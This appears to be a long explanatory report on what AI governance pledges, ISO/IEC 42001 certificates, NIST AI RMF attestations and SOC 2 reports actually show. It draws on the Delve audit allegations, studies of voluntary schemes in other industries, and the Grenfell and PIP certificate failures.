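A company that chose the minimalist version could announce that an independent firm had reviewed its compliance. Outsiders wouldn't learn whether it had passed, and the reviewer would have seen little beyond the company's own account of how it is organised. Such a review might be a sensible trial run for a company that has never had one, but it would be poor evidence for a buyer. It might also fulfil the accord's promise to hire an auditor.

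There are good reasons to expect the more thorough versions to help. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. They also warn that a reviewer with access to technical systems could leak secrets or give attackers a way in, and cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They add that staff may censor themselves if they know an outsider will read their messages, and that a mistaken pass could give everyone a false sense of security.

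Nobody has yet shown how much such reviews improve safety at AI companies. One of the paper's contributors works at METR, which the paper names as a possible reviewer, though it also suggests accountants, law firms and security auditors.

### A public yardstick or credit in advance?

Supporters of pledges argue that a public promise gives outsiders something to measure a company against. Wang and colleagues could score sixteen companies only because those companies had signed the same list of commitments. Without the list, each company could have chosen its own definition of responsible behaviour and claimed to meet it. A promise can also become enforceable later, as company frameworks did in California.

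Critics reply that companies get the benefit when they sign. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermarking scheme without disclosing enough for anyone to test it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the White House's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Critics have made a similar complaint about the UN Global Compact, a much older corporate pledge.

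Both descriptions can fit the same pledge at different times. In July 2025 a company that signed the EU code gained the Commission's trust before implementing all of it, which is close to what the critics describe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider whose practices fall short of the act, and the code gives it a detailed list of things to check. The 2023 commitments never reached that stage, and two years later researchers had to develop their own criteria for judging them, relying on what companies had chosen to publish.

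It is too early to tell whether the White House Accord's signatories will keep their promises. They received favourable publicity in September, more than three months before the first deadline. The deadlines give buyers a reason to ask for documents instead of relying on a signature alone. From February 2027, a customer of any of the six companies can ask who the auditor is, whether that firm helped design the controls, which models and risks it is examining, and when it will report. A company that has kept its promises should be able to answer most of these questions without revealing secrets.

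## What does an AI certificate cover, and how can it mislead?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires an audit, unlike a pledge, which a company can sign without letting anyone inspect its work. The certificate shows that the company's processes for managing AI met a published standard, not that any of its models is accurate, fair or safe. Companies also buy SOC 2 reports on security and attestations to NIST's AI RMF, and customers often treat all three documents as the same kind of certification.

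### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles, records and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. Under clauses 4 to 10, a company must define the system's scope, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls, and the company writes a Statement of Applicability in which it states which controls it uses and explains why it has left any out.

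A certification audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the main documents to decide whether the company is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The audit firm Coalfire sells a practice run. *Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks* (Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a series of interviews on the clauses and the annex. Coalfire then classes each gap as a major or minor nonconformity. In the real audit, a company has to fix any major nonconformities before it gets a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year.

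Suppose the careless hiring firm applies for a certificate. The auditor finds the memo about the gap between men and women and asks what management did about it. If nobody made a decision, the auditor should report a nonconformity, so the standard requires more than Measure 2.11 of the AI RMF. But the firm sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it might still pass if its managers followed their procedure and recorded that they accepted the gap. The auditor wouldn't normally remeasure the gap by running the ranking tool on test applications.

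The certificate names the holder, the standard, the certifier, the dates and the scope, but a customer who sees only a logo on a website sees none of these details. The scope can be easy to miss even on the certificate itself. On an older security certificate for the software company Workday, EY CertifyPoint limited the certification to the "assets, services and locations" listed in a section at the back, and to one dated version of the Statement of Applicability.

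### Two announcements and their scope

In January 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). It named the certifier, Schellman, and the body that accredits Schellman, so a reader could check both. It also said the certificate validated a framework with elements such as "Rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". A hurried reader could conclude that Schellman had verified how Claude behaves, but an auditor working to this standard checks that the company has a testing process and follows it.

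The announcement names no products. Anthropic lists the certificate among its credentials on a help page about its commercial products, and sends users of the consumer versions of Claude to a different page. Those users can't assume that the certificate covers the consumer versions, though it may. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms an entry for ISO/IEC 42001 and describes the standard in general terms, but doesn't give the certificate's scope. To check the scope, a customer needs the certificate itself, which Anthropic offers through its Trust Center.

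The certificate held by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, is easier to check. Workday (2025) announced the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman in June 2025 and said the certificate affirmed its leadership in "fostering trust in its products and services". Workday's compliance page lists the products the certificate applies to, including its payroll, talent management and human capital management software. HiredScore AI for Recruiting isn't on that list, although Workday names it under its SOC 2 report.

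An employer choosing software to screen applicants could easily read the announcement and assume that the certificate covers HiredScore. One of the broader product names might include it, or Workday might add it after a later audit. Until Workday confirms that HiredScore is covered, the employer shouldn't count the certificate in the product's favour.

### Attestations to a framework that nobody certifies

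In the same announcement, Workday reported an "independent attestation of alignment" with the AI RMF from Coalfire. It called the attestation and the ISO certificate "accreditations" in one sentence and "certifications" in the next. Only the ISO document is a certification, and neither is an accreditation, which is what certifiers themselves receive. NIST has no certification scheme for the AI RMF, so the attestation is Coalfire's own opinion. Selling such an opinion is legitimate, but it is only as reliable as the criteria and evidence behind it.

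Coalfire's Mandy Pote said Workday had explained the design of its AI programme and provided "clear documentation and evidence to substantiate its AI risk practices". In a longer post, Workday wrote that Coalfire had evaluated its "AI processes". Neither description mentions Coalfire testing a model. Yet Workday added that the two evaluations "validate our commitment to the highest standards of responsible AI, including fairness testing". A personnel manager could take this to mean that outsiders had tested the software for fairness. Workday's *Responsible AI Practices* page has almost the same sentence but omits "fairness testing", which makes it less likely to mislead.

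Pote and colleagues explain how Coalfire assessed Google's Vertex AI platform in 2023. Coalfire turned the AI RMF's categories and subcategories into 72 objectives and analysed each one across the life of an AI system. If it did the same for Workday, it looked at far more than a company would by choosing a few convenient subcategories. But the description includes no pass mark for an objective, so both hiring firms might meet an objective drawn from Measure 2.11. Coalfire's post also swaps the meanings of Measure and Manage, which is probably an editing slip but gives a buyer another reason to ask for the criteria.

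In NIST's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, a case study of Workday, the company describes work that an assessor could examine: it compared its existing controls with the framework, found areas to refine, set up an advisory board and wrote a questionnaire for AI tools it buys. NIST added a notice that it "does not validate or endorse any individual organization" or its approach. Workday's customers should therefore read the case study as Workday's account of its own work, even though NIST published it.

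Dayforce (2026), another seller of personnel software, announced the same pair of documents in February 2026. On its *AI Risk Management* page, Coalfire also offers to build AI RMF programmes for clients, so a buyer should ask whether an assessor helped design what it later assessed. Nothing in Workday's announcement suggests that Coalfire did this for Workday.

A good attestation report states its limits early. HITRUST's *AI Risk Management Insights Report* (2024), a sample for a fictional company, identifies the version of the requirements HITRUST used and refers to a defined scope in its opening letter. Workday's compliance page says only that its AI RMF attestation applies to "Workday, Inc.", so a customer would have to read the attestation to learn whether Coalfire assessed a particular product.

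### Why the certificate doesn't show compliance with the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and much of the work to meet ISO/IEC 42001 would help with that. But the act also sets requirements for each system, including its accuracy, training data, documentation and human oversight. A certificate for an organisation's processes doesn't show that its hiring tool, for example, meets those requirements.

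The act and the standard also treat risk differently. The act covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company chooses its own objectives and risk criteria, so it could accept a risk to job applicants that the act would require it to reduce.

The certificate also doesn't bring a presumption of conformity, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of the EU's harmonised standards. An international committee finished it in 2023, before the EU adopted the act, and European standards bodies have since worked on a separate quality-management standard to fit the law. A hiring-software seller that holds a certificate may have a head start on the duties that begin in December 2027, but it still has to meet them.

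### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC 2 is older than the AI standards and covers how a company handles customers' data. An independent accounting firm examines the company's controls and gives its opinion in an attestation report. Companies say they are "SOC 2 certified", but the auditor issues no certificate, and the opinion can be unfavourable. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others.

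A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, typically three months to a year. The company describes its system and vouches for the description. The auditor chooses the tests, records the results and writes the opinion. For instance, if a company promises to remove former employees' access within a day, the auditor might pick 20 people who left and compare each person's last day with the date their account was closed.

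A buyer can learn a great deal about security from those results, including any exceptions, but not whether a hiring tool ranks women fairly.

### The Delve affair

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days instead of months. In December 2025 an anonymous email told several hundred of its clients that their audit reports were fraudulent and that a spreadsheet with links to the reports had been open to the public. In March 2026 deepdelver (2026), an anonymous author who worked for one of those clients, published an analysis of the files in *Delve*.

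In this analysis, deepdelver's text search found one stock sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, most of which were drafts. People often repeat this as 493 reports being nearly identical, which is a broader claim than the search supports. Shared sentences are weak evidence of fraud, because companies often use the same templates to describe the same controls.

The test results are much more damaging. According to deepdelver, all 259 Type II files had the same tests and conclusions. In every one, the auditor supposedly couldn't test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the audit period. Even if each client had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. Every file also reported no security incidents, in a sentence with the same missing word.

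The allegation that Delve wrote conclusions before the evidence came in is based on some drafts that already contained the auditor's conclusions, although the client hadn't yet supplied a description of its company, a network diagram or a signature. An auditor can prepare a blank form in advance, but it is dishonest to fill in the results before seeing the evidence.

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied faking reports or evidence. It said that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and issued the final reports, that standard wording was normal, and that its pre-filled board minutes were templates for clients to edit. This explains similar descriptions of controls better than it explains identical results. deepdelver compared drafts with final reports and said that the text was the same, apart from the auditor's signature on the final version. That would weaken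 any argument that the results in the drafts were placeholders that auditors later replaced. deepdelver's article illustrates this with only a few companies, so a fuller comparison of final reports would be the best test of Delve's defence.

Delve's chief executive later apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik offered free repeat audits, said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, and stopped all automation involved in audit work. He didn't admit fabrication. He also accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretences, stealing data and running a smear campaign with fabricated and selective claims. If the source was hostile, that is a reason to check the analysis carefully, but Kaushik himself identified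 the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's.

The anonymous author isn't a neutral witness. According to the article, the author's company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, and said nothing when Delve's software used them to answer a customer's questionnaire. People seldom invent admissions like that, but a company that had misled its customers would have a motive to blame its supplier.

Several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Also in March, malware hit LiteLLM, an AI project that had used Delve for its certifications. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) pointed out that malware can get past even a company with sound policies, so the attack is not evidence that LiteLLM's audit was false. After the anonymous author published a second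 article, the start-up programme Y Combinator reportedly asked Delve to leave, as Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* recounts.

Lawsuits followed a data breach at Mercor, a supplier to AI companies. According to Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, Lisa Gill filed a class action in federal court in California on 1 April 2026, alleging that Mercor had failed to maintain basic cybersecurity protections. Another case filed that day, *Deboni v. Mercor.io Corporation*, names only Mercor as a defendant, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The same site also mentions a class action connecting Mercor, LiteLLM and Delve. A court could find that Mercor protected people's data badly without deciding whether Delve's reports were genuine.

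Delve's clients may be liable even if Delve deceived them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be responsible for them. Under the FTC's test for deception, a company that publishes a false security claim can't escape liability by showing that it believed the claim.

### Checking the scope, the auditor and the evidence

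A misleading certificate may be genuine but irrelevant to the product, or it may come from an audit that was careless or never took place. A buyer needs different checks for each problem.

| Problem | Example | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| A true certificate read too broadly | An employer assumes that Workday's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers HiredScore | The company, products, sites and dates in the scope, and the controls in the Statement of Applicability |
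| A weak audit | An auditor reads the policy on bias testing but never asks for a result | Whether the certifier holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular; in a SOC 2 report, the tests, sample sizes and exceptions |
| A fabricated audit | Someone writes the results before the auditor sees any evidence, as deepdelver alleges | The certifier's register, the accounting firm's licence, and confirmation from the auditor, through contact details the supplier didn't provide |

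Registers are more useful for ISO certificates than for SOC 2 reports, which companies usually share in confidence. Calling the auditor may not expose a false report either. If deepdelver is right, real audit firms signed reports that Delve wrote, and they would presumably have confirmed their signatures. A large customer, which may hold reports on dozens of suppliers, has a better option. It can compare the results sections of reports by the same auditor and look for identical findings about very different companies.

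Many buyers do none of this. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* argues that SOC 2 has become a "checkbox exercise", though Oliver hadn't verified the allegations against Delve. When customers check only that a report exists, a supplier has little reason to pay for a thorough audit. The writer who investigated Delve negotiated a SOC 2 package down from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test included.

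Some of that author's customers accepted the report without reading it. Others asked to see the penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, or the latest risk assessment. The company had never had a penetration test, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work. An employer buying a hiring tool can similarly ask for the latest bias test of the version it will use, including the test's data and date.

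## Do voluntary schemes in other industries attract the better performers?

Research on older voluntary schemes gives little support to the idea that careful companies are more likely than careless ones to join. This matters to buyers who have no time to check a supplier's evidence and might rely on membership instead. Members of a chemical-industry programme polluted more than similar companies outside it, and websites with a well-known privacy seal were more likely than others to be untrustworthy. Certification to the environmental standard ISO 14001 has a better record, though studies of it disagree.

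### Two reasons to join

Joining a scheme signals good practice if joining is easier for careful firms than for careless ones. A factory with good pollution records can pass an audit with little extra work, while one that hides violations has to clean up first or risk exposure.

If joining is easy and nobody checks, careless firms may gain more than careful ones, because they face more complaints, lawsuits and inspections and so have more use for a respectable badge. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer mainly attracts the people or firms whose hidden faults make them the worst candidates for it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, distinguish this from moral hazard, in which firms that have already joined shirk the effort they promised. They add that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes good and bad firms look alike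 to outsiders.

A seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if good firms are more likely than bad ones to carry it. The earlier example of 100 suppliers met this condition, because careful firms were more likely to make the claim. Under adverse selection, bad firms are more likely to carry the seal, so it is a reason for suspicion.

### Schemes that attracted worse performers

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to take part. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in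 its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government record of factories' toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with what they expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

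Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. So were large firms and firms with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so hiding poor performance wasn't the only reason to join. Members improved no faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms.

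The data have weaknesses. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox also had to estimate the size of many plants in earlier years, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, call the production figures behind those estimates "at best, noisy and at worst, uninformative".

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads a company to join Responsible Care, its plant in Louisiana also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. That makes the Louisiana plant a fairer test. They found that members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the programme, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001.

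Privacy seals on websites had a similar problem. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, relying mainly on the sites' own assessments. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail it received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman tested a rival seal, BBBOnLine, the same way.

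| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy share of sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Edelman's figures imply that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to carry a TRUSTe seal, although most sites with the seal were trustworthy. The result held, though less strongly, when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

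BBBOnLine vetted applicants more strictly and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Edelman credits this for its better result, but three bad sites are too few to support much of a conclusion. The difference from other sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate for BBBOnLine was negative. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

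TRUSTe's record seems to have worsened as it grew. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 it certified in January 2006. He judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate, but it fits his explanation of how a weak seal can survive. Reputable early members make the seal credible, and worse firms can then profit from it until customers notice. A good record among the first companies to hold an AI certificate would therefore be a poor guide to those that get one later.

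Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's tests differed from TRUSTe's rules. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for TRUSTe's seal if its privacy policy allowed this. TRUSTe, which sold the seal, used its blog to dispute an earlier version of the findings. It said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy and that some of the worst examples had left the programme. It also conceded that, as an accreditation programme, it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

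The United Nations Global Compact asks even less of its members. A company joins by having its chief executive write a letter supporting ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It must report on its progress each year, but the Compact doesn't verify the reports and expels members only for failing to submit them. Critics accuse members of "bluewashing", or using their association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to hide a poor record.

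Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 US companies from 2000 to 2010 using scores from a ratings firm. The ratings list strengths, such as having a recycling programme or a human-rights policy, separately from concerns, such as hazardous waste or labour controversies. They treat strengths as easy to acquire and concerns as hard to fix, and cite research in which the environmental concerns, but not the strengths, matched companies' actual pollution.

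Companies that later joined the Compact already scored higher than other companies on both strengths and concerns. After they joined, both scores rose further compared with those of non-members over the same years. Members added policies and programmes while their costlier problems got worse.

Only 42 of the 2,950 companies were members, so a few bad cases could have influenced the result. Joining might also attract scrutiny, which would lead raters to record more problems. When Berliner and Prakash allowed for this, concerns still rose, but the evidence was weaker. The difference before joining comes from simple averages, so it may partly reflect the members' size, since large companies have more to rate.

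### Certified factories that did better

ISO 14001 is the closest of these schemes to the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment, but it doesn't set limits on pollution. Outside auditors certify that the organisation meets the requirements.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They concluded that certification reduced the time facilities spent in breach of government rules, even after allowing for past compliance. *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

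Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits stop firms from shirking and that the standard's good reputation makes certification worth its cost. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. An audit can also uncover violations, which makes certification riskier for a firm with something to hide. These factors could plausibly make certification a useful signal, but the researchers had no direct evidence that they explain the result. A manager who sought a certificate might have just decided to take compliance seriously and improved the facility anyway.

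The studies also mainly concern improvement after certification. ISO 14001 is open even to firms with poor compliance records, and a dirty factory that improves can still be dirtier than an uncertified one, so a buyer can't assume that certified factories are cleaner.

Other research is less favourable. In *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, a systematic review of 94 studies, Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017) describe contradictory findings and a literature that tends towards predictable, optimistic results. Researchers measured environmental performance in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Berliner and Prakash mention one study in which certification did not improve British facilities' regulatory performance. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) argue that some firms may obtain the certificate for its prestige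 without doing enough of what the standard requires.

Standards bodies continue to promote more favourable results. EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) reports preliminary Canadian research in which a 1% increase in certifications was associated with 0.14% lower emissions per unit of GDP. This correlation is across whole economies, where many other things could have changed at the same time, and it doesn't show that any certified company was cleaner than its competitors.

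### Did outside checks fix the weaker schemes?

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had told the public that it recertified every company each year. The agency alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. If TRUSTe certified about 1,500 sites throughout that period, it skipped roughly one review in ten. The company agreed to pay $200,000. The FTC (2015) made the order final in March, banning TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

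The case shows that a certifier can fail to carry out its own checks for years without losing its customers. It doesn't prove Edelman's findings, because a site can behave well without its annual review. The FTC acted against the certifier here, whereas in the BetterHelp case it acted against a company that displayed a seal.

Responsible Care's managers responded to criticism by changing the programme. The industry told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a security programme with outside verification. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, members argued fiercely about third-party certification. The programme made it mandatory from 2005.

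Two later studies tested whether the certification requirement helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Berliner and Prakash had cited a 2013 draft of the emissions study as evidence that members began to pollute less than non-members once audits started, but the published version doesn't support that.

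These results make it hard to credit audits alone for ISO 14001's better record. One possible reason for the disappointing result is that Responsible Care had come to require mostly what the law already did, so auditing compliance with it could achieve little. Quality Digest reports that by 2002 only 25% of the program's requirements went beyond the law, down from 87% in 1988.

Sanctions may matter more. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the researcher Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing accident risk. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But nuclear power had few companies and limited competition. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when nearly all firms in an industry join a scheme at once, there are no outsiders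 left for comparison.

Government programmes can work without such drastic powers. Berliner and Prakash cite a study which found that participants in a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency programme cut toxic emissions more than other firms. The public could follow those emissions through the Toxic Release Inventory, but that was also true under Responsible Care, so publishing results isn't enough either. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says effective schemes commonly have impartial evaluation and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

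### How AI frameworks compare

The main AI schemes each provide some of these conditions.

| Scheme | Outside check | Penalty for falling short | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to follow the NIST AI RMF | None | None from NIST; regulators can act if the claim is deceptive | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Audits of the company's processes | The certifier can withdraw the certificate | The certificate's existence and scope, but not usually the audit findings |
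| EU code for general-purpose AI | Monitoring by the Commission's AI Office | Fines if the company also breaks the AI Act | A list of signatories |
| White House Accord | A promised outside auditor | None so far | None among the promises with deadlines |

A company can claim to follow the AI RMF with almost no effort or expense, and the claim meets none of the conditions, so it is the most exposed to adverse selection. Membership of the Global Compact is similar, except that the Compact requires an annual report. The EU's code has the strongest penalties. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to ISO 14001, but companies certified to ISO 14001 also faced environmental inspectors and had to report emissions to the government. A seller of hiring software may have no comparable public record of how its tool treats applicants.

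This doesn't show that companies citing AI frameworks are worse than others. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledges can't answer this question, because all sixteen companies had signed and the scores measured what the companies disclosed. A study like King and Lenox's would need comparable results from companies inside and outside a scheme, preferably from before and after the members joined. King and Lenox warn that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible".

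Edelman's method may be easier to copy, because SiteAdvisor could test websites without their owners' help. Researchers could send the same invented job applications through 100 hiring tools, half of them from sellers that cite the AI RMF, and compare how the two groups rank men and women. But some sellers might refuse access to their tools, which could bias the results if careless sellers refused more often.

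## What happened when certificates were taken as proof that products were safe?

Companies have held genuine certificates while their products or factories were dangerous. Three of the best-documented cases are the flammable panels on Grenfell Tower in London, breast implants filled with unapproved silicone, and a clothing factory in Karachi whose exits were locked when it burned. In each case an outside assessor had done some checking, which is more than most AI frameworks involve. These cases show how a certificate can fail, but they are known because they went so badly wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often certificates fail.

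### Grenfell Tower

The panels on the tower, sold as Reynobond 55 PE, each had a 3-millimetre sheet of polyethylene between two thin layers of aluminium. A specialist firm could rivet them flat to a frame or fold them into trays, called cassettes, that hang on hidden rails. In January 2008 the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body, issued a certificate covering both forms. It stated that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Class 0 was a British fire rating that official guidance accepted for the outer walls of buildings over 18 metres tall.

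The evidence for that sentence came from other versions of the panel, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024).

| | Panels on the tower | What the BBA's evidence covered |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Ordinary polyethylene | A fire-retardant core, in the British tests for Class 0 |
| Form | Cassette | Riveted, in the European tests |
| Colour | Smoke silver and pure white | Three other colours and finishes |

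The manufacturer, Arconic, knew that the panel's fire performance depended on whether it was riveted or in cassette form. In December 2004 a French laboratory had tested the ordinary panel both ways for Arconic. The riveted version earned a good European rating, but the laboratory stopped the cassette test early because the panel was giving off too much heat. Arconic's contract with the BBA required it to disclose its test data, but it sent only the riveted result. The Inquiry concluded that this was deliberate and dishonest. In 2010 an Arconic manager wrote that the cassette form's failure to reach the European rating had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!" In 2011 the laboratory stopped a second cassette test early. Two days after the manager heard about it, the BBA sent him a report confirming that the certificate was still valid.

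In April 2014 Arconic gave the certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, to support the use of its panels on Grenfell Tower. Harley passed it to Rydon, the main contractor, and Studio E, the architects. All three now had a document that appeared to show an independent body had judged the panels suitable for tall buildings.

A careful reader could have spotted some of the gaps. The certificate said that the British tests used a "fire retardant sample", and warned that other colours might perform differently. The Inquiry thought any reasonably competent professional should have read the whole document and not relied only on the words about Class 0. But nobody outside Arconic and its laboratory could have learned about the cassette test from the certificate. Arconic argued that designers were responsible for choosing suitable products. The Inquiry partly agreed, but said designers can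 only choose well if they have the necessary information.

The BBA also made mistakes unrelated to Arconic's concealment. It agreed to certify the panel as it left the factory, although the European fire test works only on a panel already prepared for fixing. It accepted a test of a solid aluminium sheet as evidence about the back of the composite panel. It asked a fire laboratory for advice on that question, then withdrew the request before the answer came.

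Insulation makers used tests and certificates in similar ways. Celotex, whose foam was behind the panels, had a certificate from Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building inspectors. The foam had passed a large-scale fire test as part of a wall that also contained fire-resistant boards, but Celotex's marketing didn't mention the boards. A buyer who relied on the test and built the wall without them would have had a wall that the test didn't cover.

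The Grenfell Tower fire on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people, and the panels were the main reason it spread so fast. The Inquiry held both Arconic and the BBA responsible for the misleading statement about Class 0, but a public inquiry can't decide anyone's civil or criminal liability. Police have sent prosecutors files on 20 companies and 54 people, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter and fraud. Prosecutors were still reviewing the evidence in October, as IBTimes UK's *Police Build £2M Replica of Grenfell Tower* (2026) reported, and have promised to decide on charges before the tenth anniversary in June 2027. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect difficult cases, partly because so many companies shared responsibility for the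 building.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, needed a CE mark to sell its silicone breast implants in the European Union. It chose a route that required an outside organisation, called a notified body, to audit its quality system and examine its design documents, and it appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The approval covered PIP's procedures and a design that specified a particular silicone gel, but it did not involve opening finished implants to check what they contained.

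PIP put the CE mark on every implant, where it suggested much more than had been certified. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, found in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) that the mark inspires trust because it is meant to assure people that production went through strict controls. Patients relied on it, including many outside the EU, and so did distributors in countries such as Brazil and Bulgaria.

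From late 2002, PIP filled implants with a cheaper gel not approved for that use. TÜV visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. The implants had been rupturing unusually often, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and TÜV then suspended its certificates.

Criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers of fraud and treated TÜV as one of the victims. Civil courts have been considering for more than a decade whether TÜV also owed the women money.

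| Year | Court | Decision about TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court in Toulon | Liable |
| 2015 | Appeal court in Aix-en-Provence | Not at fault |
| 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to inspect implants, but a duty to act on warning signs |
| 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturned the 2015 decision |
| 2021 | Appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris | Liable, but in Paris only from September 2006 |
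| 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV had failed in its duties, but parts of the appeal rulings could not stand |

When the 2015 ruling cleared TÜV, women who had each received €3,400 in provisional compensation had to pay it back, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*.

The EU ruling arose from a claim by Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sought €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But a notified body that has evidence that a device may break the rules must take all the steps needed to do its job. The court's press release, *Judgment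 in Case C-219/15* (2017), adds that the checks exist to protect patients, while national law determines whether patients can claim compensation.

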